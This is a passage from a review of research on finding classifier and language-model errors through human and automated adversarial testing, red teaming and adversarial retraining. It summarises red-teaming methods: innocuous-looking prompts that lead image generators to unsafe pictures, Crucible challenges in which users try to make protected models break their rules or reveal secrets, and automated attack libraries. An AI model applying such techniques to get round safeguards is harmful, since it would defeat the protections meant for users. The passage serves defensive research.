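In one experiment, they built the classifier from their dog-and-cat example and let the algorithm check the true labels of 20% of the confident "cat" answers. Three of the groups the algorithm formed were white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. It soon drew less often from the white cats, which the classifier mostly got right, and kept drawing chihuahuas until there were none left. The algorithm's total reward was closer to the best possible than that of random choice, ranking by uncertainty, or either of two methods that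 look for cases unlike the training data.

This works only if the errors form groups and the features can separate those groups from other cases. If the features recorded shapes but not colours, black dogs and white dogs would end up in the same group and the algorithm would do no better than chance. Errors also have to be fairly common. Lakkaraju and colleagues ensured this in three of their four datasets by removing whole kinds of case from the training data. With the hate-speech filter described at the start, only about one in 19,000 of the pages it lets through is hateful. Until somebody happens to find the first one, no group has produced an error, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing one group over another.

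### Should the tenth similar error count as much as the first?

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, accept most of this approach but object to how it rewards errors. If every error earns a reward of 1, the tenth picture of the same kind of white dog counts as much as the first picture of a new kind. Five nearly identical errors also count as much as five that show how far a blind spot extends, and an isolated case counts as much as one that resembles thousands of others. The bandit makes this worse because it stays with a group once it finds many errors there. When Bansal and Weld ran it on their own version of the pet pictures, the first five errors it found were mostly tabby cats near a cage.

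They propose to score the whole set of errors instead. If $S$ is the set of confident errors found so far, its value is

$$\sum_{x} c(x) \, \max_{q \in S} \, \text{sim}(x, q),$$

where the sum runs over all cases $x$ in the pool, $c(x)$ is the model's confidence in its answer, and $\text{sim}(x, q)$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. Each case counts only through the known error that resembles it most. Suppose a case already has a similarity of 0.8 to a known error. Finding another with a similarity of 0.9 adds only 0.1, weighted by the confidence. If the closest known error had a similarity of 0.1, the same find would add 0.8. Errors in crowded parts of the pool earn more because they resemble more cases.

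Their algorithm chooses the next case for a person to label by multiplying the estimated chance that the case is an error by the value of finding that error. The estimate starts from the model's confidence and changes with the results for similar cases. On four datasets, the algorithm scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit. On average, it reached 61% of the score of a similar algorithm that was given the locations of all the errors at the start.

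Bansal and Weld acknowledge that this comparison put the bandit at a disadvantage, because they judged it by a score it isn't designed to maximise. Even plain ranking by uncertainty scored higher. Still, their score seems the better measure for a developer who wants to know what kinds of mistake a model makes.

### Showing people what the model relies on

So far the person has only supplied labels. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, also let people write new cases, as in Beat the Machine, but told them where to aim. Their program first summarises the target model's confident answers in short rules. For film reviews, a rule might say that any review with the word "best" and without the word "bad" is positive. A crowd worker then receives a review to which the rule applies and has three options:

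- If the review is actually negative, the worker reports an error.
- If it is positive, the worker rewrites it so that it becomes negative but still fits the rule. "The best thing about this film is that it ends" would do.
- If the worker can't think of a way to do this, the worker rejects the review.

The program then checks whether the target model confidently labels the rewritten review as positive. Vandenhof and Law compared this method with the Lakkaraju bandit, scoring each by the number of errors found minus the cost of the workers' actions. Their method scored 67.5% higher on film reviews, 32.1% higher on food reviews and 68.5% higher on text messages, some of which were spam. Some of the advantage must come from the workers' freedom to write new texts, since the bandit could only choose existing ones. Workers also found many errors among the texts that the program gave them.

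Showing workers the rule helped a great deal with food reviews and text messages but not with film reviews. The rules for film reviews were also rather inaccurate, with a precision of 61%. All the target models were simple classifiers based on which words a text contains, which are among the easiest models to summarise in such rules. A language model that uses word order would probably be harder to summarise, and the rules might then mislead people more often than they help.

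Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, used a similar idea for photographs of rooms. One group of workers named the objects that identify a room, such as the microwave, oven and counter in a kitchen. Another group looked at the highlighted areas that had influenced the model in the same photograph and named what was there. For one kitchen that the model had called a conference room, they named a chair and the ceiling. The mismatch explains the error in words that a developer can use. The program then flagged similar photographs that the model had labelled confidently, without asking anyone to check them.

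With 300 photographs from each of two collections, this method's F1 score for detecting confident errors was 31% higher than the bandit's. Without human input, precision was 26% lower and recall 10% lower, so people mainly helped the program avoid false alarms. Even with their help, between 8% and 42% of the flagged photographs were false alarms, depending on the collection, the model and the type of error.

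The program in Han, Dong and Demartini's *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* uses ordinary captions, so people don't have to think about the model. For each picture, it finds the most similar pictures twice, once by comparing captions and once by comparing the features that the model uses. If the two lists differ a lot, the model probably represents the picture differently from how people describe it, and the program flags the picture as one the model may get wrong.

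This method found more confident errors than the bandit or Bansal and Weld's method when each selected the same number of pictures. But Han and colleagues used an existing collection with five captions per picture, and selected 100 suspects from about 1,000 pictures. A developer without such a collection would have to pay for about 50 captions per suspect, whereas the other two methods need labels only for the pictures they select.

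### Language models that propose tests

People who write tests by hand tend to run out of ideas. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early remedy called CheckList, a grid of language abilities and types of test, with software that generates many test cases. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs, which is nearly one and a half times as many bugs per test. People still had to come up with the content of the tests.

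AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced in 2022, uses a language model to do much of that work. The person chooses a topic and the language model suggests tests for it. The program runs the tests on the target model, and the person judges the results and decides where to look next. Failed tests guide later suggestions. According to the survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), AdaTest made users 5–10 times more effective at finding bugs.

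*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) shows a later version, AdaTest++, being used to test a sentiment classifier. The auditor had opened the topic "Sanitation work" under "Profession". The classifier failed four of the six tests collected there because it treated neutral mentions of these jobs as negative. AdaTest++ displays all topics as a tree so that auditors can see what they have covered. It also has a separate area for suggesting new topics and a "Not sure" button for results that the auditor can't judge.

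Unlike the SEARCH oracle, a person who steers the search can stop while many errors remain. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes a model that detects whether two questions mean the same thing. Earlier researchers had used AdaTest to repair the model's handling of six concepts until failures became hard to find. A new system called CoDev then quickly found about five more kinds of bug for each concept, with many failures of each kind. CoDev trains a small separate model for each concept and has GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write sentences on which the small model and the main model disagree.

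Language models can also help people write examples to fool a target model, as on Dynabench. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) gave writers of reading-comprehension questions a "generative annotation assistant", which suggests questions that they can accept, change or reject. Across 20 experimental settings, the assistants made writing more than 30% faster and raised the fooling rate more than fivefold. If both gains apply to the same writers, a question that fools the model takes about a seventh of the time it took before. The original fooling rate must have been below 20%, since five times anything higher would be more than 100%. Writers who already fool the model a third of the time, as those on Dynabench did, can't expect the same improvement.

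In the study from 2025 that supplied the "dejected" example, Lippmann and colleagues let a language model do the whole job and compared it with people. They started from confident errors, many of which came from TextFooler and a similar program that changes single characters. For each one, either a person or GPT-3.5 Turbo, another OpenAI model, went through three steps:

1. Describe in words what may have caused the error, for example that the classifier is sensitive to less common words such as "dejected".
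2. Suggest a different cause that might produce other errors on the same topic.
3. Write a new text to match one of these descriptions, and label it.

Adding the new texts to the classifiers' training data reduced confident errors by a little over a fifth on average, whether the texts came from people or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The human version took 168 participants and cost $1,072, while GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the same number of descriptions and texts for $46. A newer model would probably write better texts.

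### Where does the correct answer come from?

The labeling cost per error found depends on the share of proposals that are real errors. At Lin and colleagues' price of $0.03 per label, checking randomly chosen pages that the hate-speech filter lets through would cost about $570 per error, because only one in 19,000 is hateful. A good search method lowers this cost by proposing a larger share of real errors, but someone still has to label its proposals.

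Programs can get some answers without people. One option is to compare several models. Ma and colleagues describe DeepXplore, a system that generates pictures on which models behave differently. If two models give a picture different labels, at least one of them is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. If all the models have the same gap in their training data, they will agree on the wrong answer and the program won't detect the error. Another option is to use a known relation between cases. DeepTest, a system for testing self-driving cars, alters pictures of the road in ways that should leave the correct steering roughly unchanged. This method needs no labels, but somebody has to know such a relation, and few tasks have one as clear.

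The remaining option is to trust whoever wrote the case. In the 2025 study, the person or language model that wrote a text also labelled it, and nobody else confirmed the label. Automatic checks removed texts that were shorter than 40 characters or too unlike the training data, but these checks can't detect wrong labels. Several participants had not fully understood natural language inference, one of the three tasks, so some of their labels were probably wrong. A language model that labels its own texts can also make the same mistake as the target model, and the program would then discard a real error because the two labels match. If only the labelling model is wrong, the program would count the target model's correct answer as an error.

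For this reason, some projects have a language model write the examples and ask people to judge them. *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* (Allen, He and Gadiraju, 2023) mentions a natural language inference dataset that was built this way with GPT-3. Training on it produced better models. Language models can also help with the judging. The survey that reported AdaTest's results cites work in which criticism written by a model helped people notice flaws they had overlooked.

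When a language model writes the cases, checking them can easily cost more than writing them. Lippmann and colleagues added 2,668 new texts to their three training sets. Having three people label each text at $0.03 per label would have cost about $240, five times as much as the language model's work. The real figure would probably be higher, because Lin and colleagues set that price for headlines and sentences, and some of the new texts were film reviews, which take longer to read.

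## Do people and programs find the same errors?

In *Beat the Machine*, the players and the standard check found different kinds of error, but only the players could search the whole web. To find out whether people and programs search differently, researchers have to give both the same model, starting texts and rules.

### Swapping words in film reviews

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked 43 crowd workers to change a RoBERTa model's answers by replacing individual words in film reviews. The model labelled reviews as positive or negative and classified 93.8% of them correctly. Each worker received four reviews and had to keep them grammatical and preserve their sentiment. Workers saw the model's new confidence after each change, and coloured highlights showed which words most affected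 its answer. They flipped the model's answer for 86% of reviews in a practice round without the rules about grammar and sentiment, and for 49% with those rules.

Four programs attacked the same 170 reviews. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. Genetic keeps a pool of altered reviews and alters the promising ones further. BAE uses a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text, and SememePSO swaps words that share basic units of meaning. Other crowd workers then judged the sentiment and naturalness of every altered review.

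| | Answer flipped | Sentiment kept, where flipped | Flipped with sentiment kept | More grammar errors than the original | Queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 58% | about 28% | 35% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38% | 86% | about 33% | 37% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43% | 82% | about 35% | 92% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99% | 93% | about 92% | 57% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | about 82% | 22% | 140,956 |

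The third column of figures is the product of the first two. It is approximate because the researchers left out reviews that the judges rated exactly neutral.

People did worst at keeping the sentiment. In 42% of their successes, the judges disagreed with the original label, so the model may well have been right to change its answer. Among the valid successes, people's reviews and the programs' did not differ significantly in how natural they sounded. Researchers with experience in language processing flipped fewer answers than the crowd workers did.

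Mozes and colleagues conclude that people are much more efficient than programs, because people needed 11 queries to the model and the programs needed hundreds or thousands. This count excludes the queries used to produce the coloured highlights, one for each word. Including them would bring the human total for a 200-word review close to BAE's. People were also slow, spending an average of 111 minutes on their four reviews, or more than an hour and a half per valid success. Breaks may account for some of that time, as may the instruction to make at least 15 changes per review.

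TextFooler flipped the model's answer on all but one of the 170 reviews, so there was at most one review where only people could fool the model. Sometimes people and programs changed the same word. One reviewer called a film one of the "dullest" they had ever seen. A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" (and "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind"), TextFooler changed it to "neatest", and SememePSO changed it to "deepest". The model classified all three versions as positive, but the judges, who read the whole review, still found each one clearly negative.

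The replacement words differed more. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) compared the words used in the valid attacks. All the programs relied on rare words, such as "galling" for "annoying". Depending on the program, the typical replacement was 4.5 to 12 times rarer in the model's training data than the original word, while the typical human replacement was 1.8 times rarer. People's choices were also closer in meaning to the original than those of every program except Genetic. About 21% of people's replacements expressed a sentiment, similar to SememePSO's share, compared with 4–14% for the other three programs.

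This difference affects how to fix the model. If a model makes an error on "galling", the word may simply be too rare in its training data, and more text could fix that. "Simplest" appears often enough, so an error there probably has another cause. A developer who tested the model only with programs could end up fixing mainly its errors on rare words.

### Rewriting true and false stories

A language model can rewrite a whole text, which is closer to what a person would do. In a preregistered experiment, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*) compared attacks by people and by such a model on a classifier that labels personal stories as true or false. They trained the classifier on Hippocorpus, a collection in which some people recounted memorable events and others made up stories from summaries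 of those events. It correctly labelled 78% of new stories from the collection.

Each attacker rewrote one story to try to change the label the classifier gave it. The new version had to keep the story's meaning, sound natural and stay within 20 words of the original length. Attackers had up to ten tries and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each one. The researchers recruited 330 people and ran 330 attacks with Llama 3.3, a language model that anyone can download. They used only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, so any valid rewrite that changed the label produced an error.

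Pfründer and colleagues excluded 37 people who had failed attention checks. Independent raters then judged whether the rewritten stories still fitted a summary of the original, and the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites. They dropped none of Llama's rewrites for this reason, but they excluded 52 of its attacks because at least one try was too short. This left 501 attacks of up to ten tries each, 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

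| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True stories made to look false | 48 of 92 (52.2%) | 5 of 118 (4.2%) |
| False stories made to look true | 69 of 131 (52.7%) | 145 of 160 (90.6%) |
| Classifier's accuracy after the attacks | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Classifier's AUC after the attacks | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Judged by the classifier's accuracy, the human and Llama attacks did about equally well. After the human attacks, the classifier was still right about 44 true and 62 false stories, or 106 of 223. After Llama's, it was right about 113 true stories but only 15 false ones, or 128 of 278. Nearly all of Llama's successes were false stories, which overall accuracy doesn't show because it combines true and false stories.

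The difference is clearer in the AUC, which here is the chance that a random true story gets a higher truthfulness score than a random false one. Suppose a true story starts with a score of 0.9 and a false one with 0.1. If both change by the average amount, Llama's rewriting raises the false story to about 0.69 and lowers the true one to 0.81. Both scores are above 0.5, so the classifier calls both stories true, but it still ranks them in the right order. People's rewriting moves the false story to about 0.49 and the true one to 0.56, which are close enough that the order is easily reversed. If Llama had rewritten every story, a developer could regain some of the lost accuracy by raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.75, but no cut-off would help much after people's rewriting.

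Both attackers lowered the classifier's AUC by more than the published comparison suggests. Pfründer and colleagues compare these AUCs with 0.86 before the attacks, but that figure is for the full test set. The attackers received only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly and confidently, so its accuracy and AUC on those stories both started at 1.

People used fewer words about thinking when a story had to look true and more when it had to look false, as one theory of lying would predict. Llama made bigger changes, but they were much the same for both goals, with longer words and fewer sentences. For one made-up story about a waffle breakfast with a niece, a person's chatty, slightly untidy version passed as true on the first try, while Llama's polished version was still narrowly classified as false, at 50.4%.

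To test whether any rewriting by Llama makes a story look true, the researchers asked it to paraphrase the stories without mentioning lies or the classifier. This made 35.4% of the false stories look true, compared with 53.8% at the first try when Llama knew the goal. So about two-thirds of its first-try success with false stories could come from rewriting alone. With true stories, it had almost no success at the first try under either instruction.

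Llama's failure with true stories may not extend to other language models. The researchers tried three open-weight models, none of them a leading model of 2026, and picked Llama because it was the most effective overall. Qwen 3, one of the other two, lowered the classifier's confidence in true stories by an average of 17 points, compared with 10 for Llama and 34 for people. The instructions also lacked examples of successful rewrites, which might have helped. Pfründer and colleagues suspect that training language models to be honest leaves them with a poor grasp of how liars write, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

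It is also unclear how much the people knew about lying in general. The classifier was right only 51–59% of the time on four other collections of true and false statements, where guessing would give about 50%. The patterns it used to identify false stories may therefore be specific to Hippocorpus, and people may have learned some of them from its feedback.

### Red teaming by people, programs and both

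For models that produce text or images, much of the comparable work is called red teaming, a search for inputs that make a model behave badly. A failure might be a harmful picture or a leaked secret, and a person or program has to judge whether each output is a failure.

In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied written requests, or prompts, that look harmless but lead image-generating models to produce unsafe pictures. They took 1,000 such prompts that people had written for an earlier public contest. They then had four language models write new prompts based on a human prompt, a description of a strategy that people had used, or both. They screened the pictures with three automatic classifiers. NudeNet checks for nudity, the Stable Diffusion filter for a list of mostly sexual concepts, and Q16 for a wider range of unsuitable content.

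| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by the Stable Diffusion filter | Flagged by Q16 | Different places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 41% | 15% | 18% | 58 |
| Language models with a human prompt | about 1,000 | 40% | 3% | 17% | 186 |
| Language models with a strategy | 1,050 | 51% | 2% | 12% | 130 |
| Language models with both | 27,650 | 31% | 36% | 12% | 535 |

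Quaye and colleagues describe the success of the mixed prompts as comparable to that of the human ones. The averages over the three classifiers are close, at 26% and 25%, but the mixed prompts did worse than the human ones on two classifiers and much better on the third, so the result depends on the classifier. The human prompts also had an advantage, because the researchers scored the pictures that contestants had submitted as harmful. For the mixed prompts, they scored one picture from each of five models, whether or not it was a success.

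The comparison of variety favours the mixed set, because 27,650 prompts will include more places than 1,000. The two smaller sets of machine-written prompts are fairer to compare with the human set, and they also included two to three times as many places as it did, so language models seem to add this kind of variety. However, Quaye and colleagues gave the models strategies that included varying the place, so the number of places partly measures whether the models followed instructions. Each machine-written set also started from people's prompts or strategies.

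*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses a larger set of data from Crucible, a website where users try to make protected language models break their rules, such as by revealing a secret. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who worked by hand solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried, while those who used a program at any point solved 69.5%. Within the second group, the rate was 76.9% for users who used only programs and 63.1% for those who used both methods.

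These users chose their own methods, which makes the figures hard to interpret. People who can write an attack program may already be more skilled. Those who mixed methods may have turned to a second one because the first had failed, which would explain why they did worse than users of programs alone. Mulla and colleagues also began by labelling every session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so a program that succeeded on its fifth try would probably be misclassified. They work for the company that runs Crucible, and they nevertheless recommend combining human ideas with automatic search.

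Programs also made many more attempts per session than people did. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The automated figure can't be the average for all 868 automated sessions, because that would total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole data set. If the manual figure is correct, the automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts, still nine times as many as the manual ones.

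*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a program that picks from a library of attack methods, and tests different libraries against the same language model. The success rate was 75% with methods people devised, 78% with methods the program proposed, and 82% with both (the paper's text gives 86%). If the two kinds of method succeeded on unrelated sets of cases, one might expect a combined rate of about 95%. The small gain suggests that they mostly succeed on the same cases.

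Other work points to some differences. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that people often miss odd-looking inputs that programs find with access to a model's internal numbers. Automatic searches don't naturally arrive at some strategies that people have discovered, even though those strategies work on many models. The paper also cites evidence that the most capable language models are now about as good at this work as experienced people.

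In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), people who worked with an automated red-teaming tool were more effective overall. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reviews studies in which automation widened the search but lacked the contextual understanding to recognise real-world harm. It adds that existing systems give little guidance on which parts of the job to leave to people.

### What the comparisons hold fixed

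A limit on the number of tries favours people over programs that search word by word. With 11 queries, TextFooler couldn't finish ranking the words of a typical film review. Without a limit, programs have the advantage, because nobody will try thousands of versions of one review. More tries might not have helped the crowd workers much, since their changes had little effect on the model's confidence after about the sixth. A limit matters less for a language model that rewrites whole texts. Llama reached its best result after three tries on average, and people after four or five.

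If researchers limit time instead, programs do better relative to people. Quaye and colleagues' language models and selection program produced the 27,650 mixed prompts in about 12 hours, while the contest behind the human prompts took months. Limiting money probably has a similar effect. The film-review workers received $12.40 each, for a total of $533, or about $11 per valid success, including their practice rounds. The study doesn't report computing costs for the programs, but a few hundred queries to a small model like the one it used should cost far less.

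Checking validity lowered the human score in both experiments with classifiers. Pfründer and colleagues say the film-review study showed that people's changes stayed valid more often than the programs', but in the study's own figures for sentiment, the programs' changes stayed valid more often. People who see a model's confidence fall as they edit may well be tempted to change the text a little too much, while TextFooler has a built-in similarity check.

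The success rates also depend on whether invalid attacks are counted as failures or dropped. Among the attacks that Pfründer and colleagues kept, people succeeded in 52% and Llama in 54%. If all 70 human rewrites that drifted in meaning and all 52 of Llama's dropped attacks counted as failures, the rates would be 40% and 45%. The difference between true and false stories would remain even if all 52 of Llama's dropped attacks had been failures with false stories. Llama would still have made 68% of false stories look true, compared with 53% for people.

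The result also depends on which people take part. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners and people who repeatedly submit the same thing, so the average entrant can make human attackers look weaker than they are. A developer who worries about a few determined experts should compare programs with the best human attackers. Researchers must also decide whether to count successes or kinds of success. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) says that many evaluations report success without enough attention to novelty and coverage, and proposes comparing methods with equal numbers of queries.

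Even the mix of starting cases can determine whether people or Llama have the higher rate. Llama's overall rate of 54% depends on 58% of its stories being false. With equal numbers of true and false stories, its rate would have been 47%, and people's would have stayed at 52%. With only false stories, Llama's rate would have been 38 points higher than people's.

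## Does training on human-found counterexamples improve a model?

Developers usually want to train a model on the errors people find in it. If a filter classifies 95% of pages correctly, only about 1 in 20 randomly chosen pages labelled for training will show an error, whereas every counterexample does. If many errors have the same cause, training on a few of them may fix the rest.

Training on counterexamples that people find has two possible problems. First, people who hunt for errors change the mix of cases in the training set. For example, a kind of page that makes up one in 1,000 pages on the web may make up half of the training set. Second, some of the errors they find may be outliers that more training can't fix, because the label is wrong, the case is ambiguous or the model lacks something it needs to get it right.

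### What too many outliers do to a straight line

Suppose that $y = x$ in 98% of cases and $y = -x$ in the other 2%, the outliers, and that $x$ is spread in the same way in both groups. A developer fits a line $y = bx$ by least squares, which means picking the slope $b$ with the smallest average squared error on the training set. If a share $q$ of the training set consists of outliers, the slope is

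$$b = (1-q) \times 1 + q \times (-1) = 1 - 2q.$$

A random sample has $q = 0.02$ and gives a slope of 0.96, which is nearly right for ordinary cases and badly wrong for outliers. The developer sees that the biggest errors are all on outliers and collects more of them. The table shows how the squared error changes, with $x$ scaled so that $x^2$ averages 1. The last column assumes that outliers still make up only 2% of the cases the model is used on.

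| Outliers in the training set | Slope | Error on ordinary cases | Error on outliers | Average error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.002 | 3.84 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | −1 | 4 | 0 | 3.92 |

When outliers make up 10% of the sample, the damage is small. When they make up half, the line predicts 0 for everything, and the average error is about 13 times what it was with a random sample.

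If the developer knows that outliers make up 2% of cases in use, she can undo this by giving each ordinary case 49 times the weight of an outlier in the half-and-half set. That brings the slope back to 0.96, but it also removes the benefit she hoped to get from the extra outliers. A better solution is a model that can tell the two groups apart, perhaps from a second input, and fit a separate line to each. Extra outliers then help it learn the outliers' line without distorting the line for ordinary cases. Language models are far more flexible than a straight line, so they may be able to do this, but only experiments can show whether they do.

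### Two controlled experiments

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups. Every worker wrote five questions about each passage, the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and marked the answers in the text. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without any model. Everyone received $0.75 per passage, and the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' questions should come from the presence of the model and not from who wrote them. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

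The researchers then built three training sets of equal size for each target model. For example, if three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those three went into the first set. Three random questions by the same group went into the second, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and three questions by the group that wrote without a model went into the third. Each BERT set had about 11,300 questions.

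The models trained on adversarial questions generally did better on adversarial tests from an earlier project. RoBERTa, which was not a target model in this study, answered 21.9%, 30.2% and 46.3% of the questions exactly right on three such tests after training on the questions that had fooled BERT. After training on ordinary questions, it scored 12.8%, 20.0% and 40.0%.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested the models on 12 existing datasets, most of them from other sources, such as news stories, school textbooks and biomedical articles. The models trained on ordinary questions usually scored higher. The next table shows the published scores averaged over all 12 datasets.

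| Model after training | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions by the same group | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4% | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| ELECTRA | 29.5% | 34.5% | 35.9% |
| RoBERTa | 38.0% | 42.6% | 43.9% |

The last two columns differ by only one to three points. Most of the loss comes from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. Even on the adversarial tests, training on these questions rarely worked better than training on a random selection of the same group's attempts.

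Mixing the counterexamples with other data did not always help either. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the 12 datasets when trained on 23,100 older questions alone. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered this to 42.2%, while adding ordinary questions raised it to 47.7%. BERT's average rose from 20.2% to 29.3% with the questions that had fooled BERT, and to 35.4% with the ordinary ones.

One likely reason is that collecting questions that fool a model changes the mix of question types. Of 1,130 ordinary questions that the researchers set aside, 148 began with "when", compared with only 50 of the same number that had fooled BERT, presumably because BERT was good at dates and the writers noticed. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore sees few examples of an easy and common type. In samples of 100, more of these questions than of the ordinary ones needed reasoning about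 numbers. This fits the main exception among the 12 datasets, DROP, whose questions often need such reasoning and were also written against a model. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on DROP after training on the questions that fooled BERT and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones.

Wrong answers may be another reason, though the study doesn't test this. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked examples were bad. Some wrong answers probably remained, and they would be most concentrated among the questions that seemed to fool the model, as wrong labels generally are.

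The other controlled experiment had a more favourable result. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round of writing was too few to show the benefits. They ran 20 rounds of natural language inference on only ten passages, with two labels instead of three. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, a second wrote against a fixed model, and a third wrote against a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and at least three other people labelled every statement.

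The test had about 1,000 statements about the same ten passages. Three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote them without a model, aiming to cover many kinds of reasoning. For the first four rounds, the training statements written without a model gave the best results. Accuracy then levelled off for that group but kept rising for the other two. After 20 rounds, the training statements written against the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than those written without a model, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. People scored 93.2%.

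The group with the fixed model finished in between, significantly ahead of the group without a model. Writing against a model therefore helped even without updates, and updating the model helped further.

The statements written against the updated model were more varied and longer, averaging 12.1 words compared with 10.1. Their labels were also harder to guess from the wording alone. A model that saw only the statements, without the passages, labeled 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% of those written without a model. It makes sense that such material is harder to learn from at first and more useful later, once a model has learned the simple patterns.

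### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Question answering | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of writing | 1 | 20 |
| Training examples per passage | about 3 | about 700 |
| Label checking | about a fifth of the questions | every statement |
| Adversarial examples used for training | successes only, or a random selection | every statement that passed the check |
| Test written without a target model | mostly existing datasets from other sources | new statements about the same ten passages |

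The last row probably matters most. Wallace and colleagues also tested their models on two existing datasets with other passages. There, the models trained on the three groups' data all had similar accuracy to the original model, which had not trained on any of the new statements. So the benefit they found does not seem to extend beyond the ten passages, and neither experiment shows that adversarial examples improve a model's performance on material from elsewhere.

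Three differences may explain why adversarial examples did harm in the question-answering experiment but not in the inference experiment. First, the inference experiment kept failed attempts along with successes, and in the question-answering experiment a random selection of attempts did much less harm than successes alone. Second, the inference experiment's labels were cleaner. Third, its models had already trained on three large collections for the same task, so 7,000 new statements could shift them less than 11,000 questions could shift a model learning question answering from scratch. The third difference can't be the whole explanation, however, because adversarial questions still harmed RoBERTa when it also trained on older questions.

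Wallace and colleagues expect that running the procedure over many more passages would make a model robust in general. That is plausible, since a model can't learn much about the rest of the world from ten passages, but it would be expensive. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, though they were still better value at the end of this experiment because further ordinary statements no longer raised accuracy. A developer who can afford only a few rounds should probably collect ordinary examples.

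### Does retraining make failures harder to find?

People worried about a model's rare but serious failures may care less about its average accuracy than about how long it takes someone to make it fail. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) measured this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a filter had to block every continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers treated any such continuation that the filter missed as a stand-in for a catastrophic failure.

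The researchers attacked the filter in three ways and retrained it after each. First, paid contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the filter missed. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and a program kept the paraphrases that the filter still missed. Finally, contractors worked with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter and suggested replacements. People labelled all the results. The training set stayed at 166,210 examples because the researchers removed an ordinary example for each adversarial one they added. By the end, about 11% of the set came from attacks.

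| Average time to find a failure | Original filter | Filter after all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining roughly doubled the time people needed to find a failure, although the estimate of 44 minutes is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 31 to 67). The failures they still found were also somewhat milder. One passage that got past the original filter had a character who was missing a hand, while one of the worst that got past the final filter only implied that somebody's father had died earlier. The passages that fooled the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining gaps existed before retraining.

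Ordinary performance didn't suffer. The filter missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a sample of about 100,000 new story excerpts, both before and after training on the counterexamples. Both versions wrongly blocked about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. Two misses are too few to reveal a modest change. This is a common problem when checking for rare failures in random samples, and it is the reason for measuring how long people take to find a failure instead.

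Search time depends on who is searching, though. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the later filters. The researchers used different strategies and still found blatant injuries that the filters missed. Doubling the search time is also a modest gain against someone determined to cause a failure, who would still need less than half an hour.

### Four rounds of hate speech

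The hate-speech project on Dynabench gives a longer record of retraining. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) began with a model trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. Twenty trained annotators then wrote about 41,000 new entries over four rounds. From the second round on, half of the entries were minimal edits that reversed a text's label. In the last two rounds, the annotators also looked for ideas on real hate sites.

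The share of entries that fooled the current model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. The models may have improved more in the final round than these figures suggest, because the annotators were also getting better at fooling them. On HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 tests for known weaknesses, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last.

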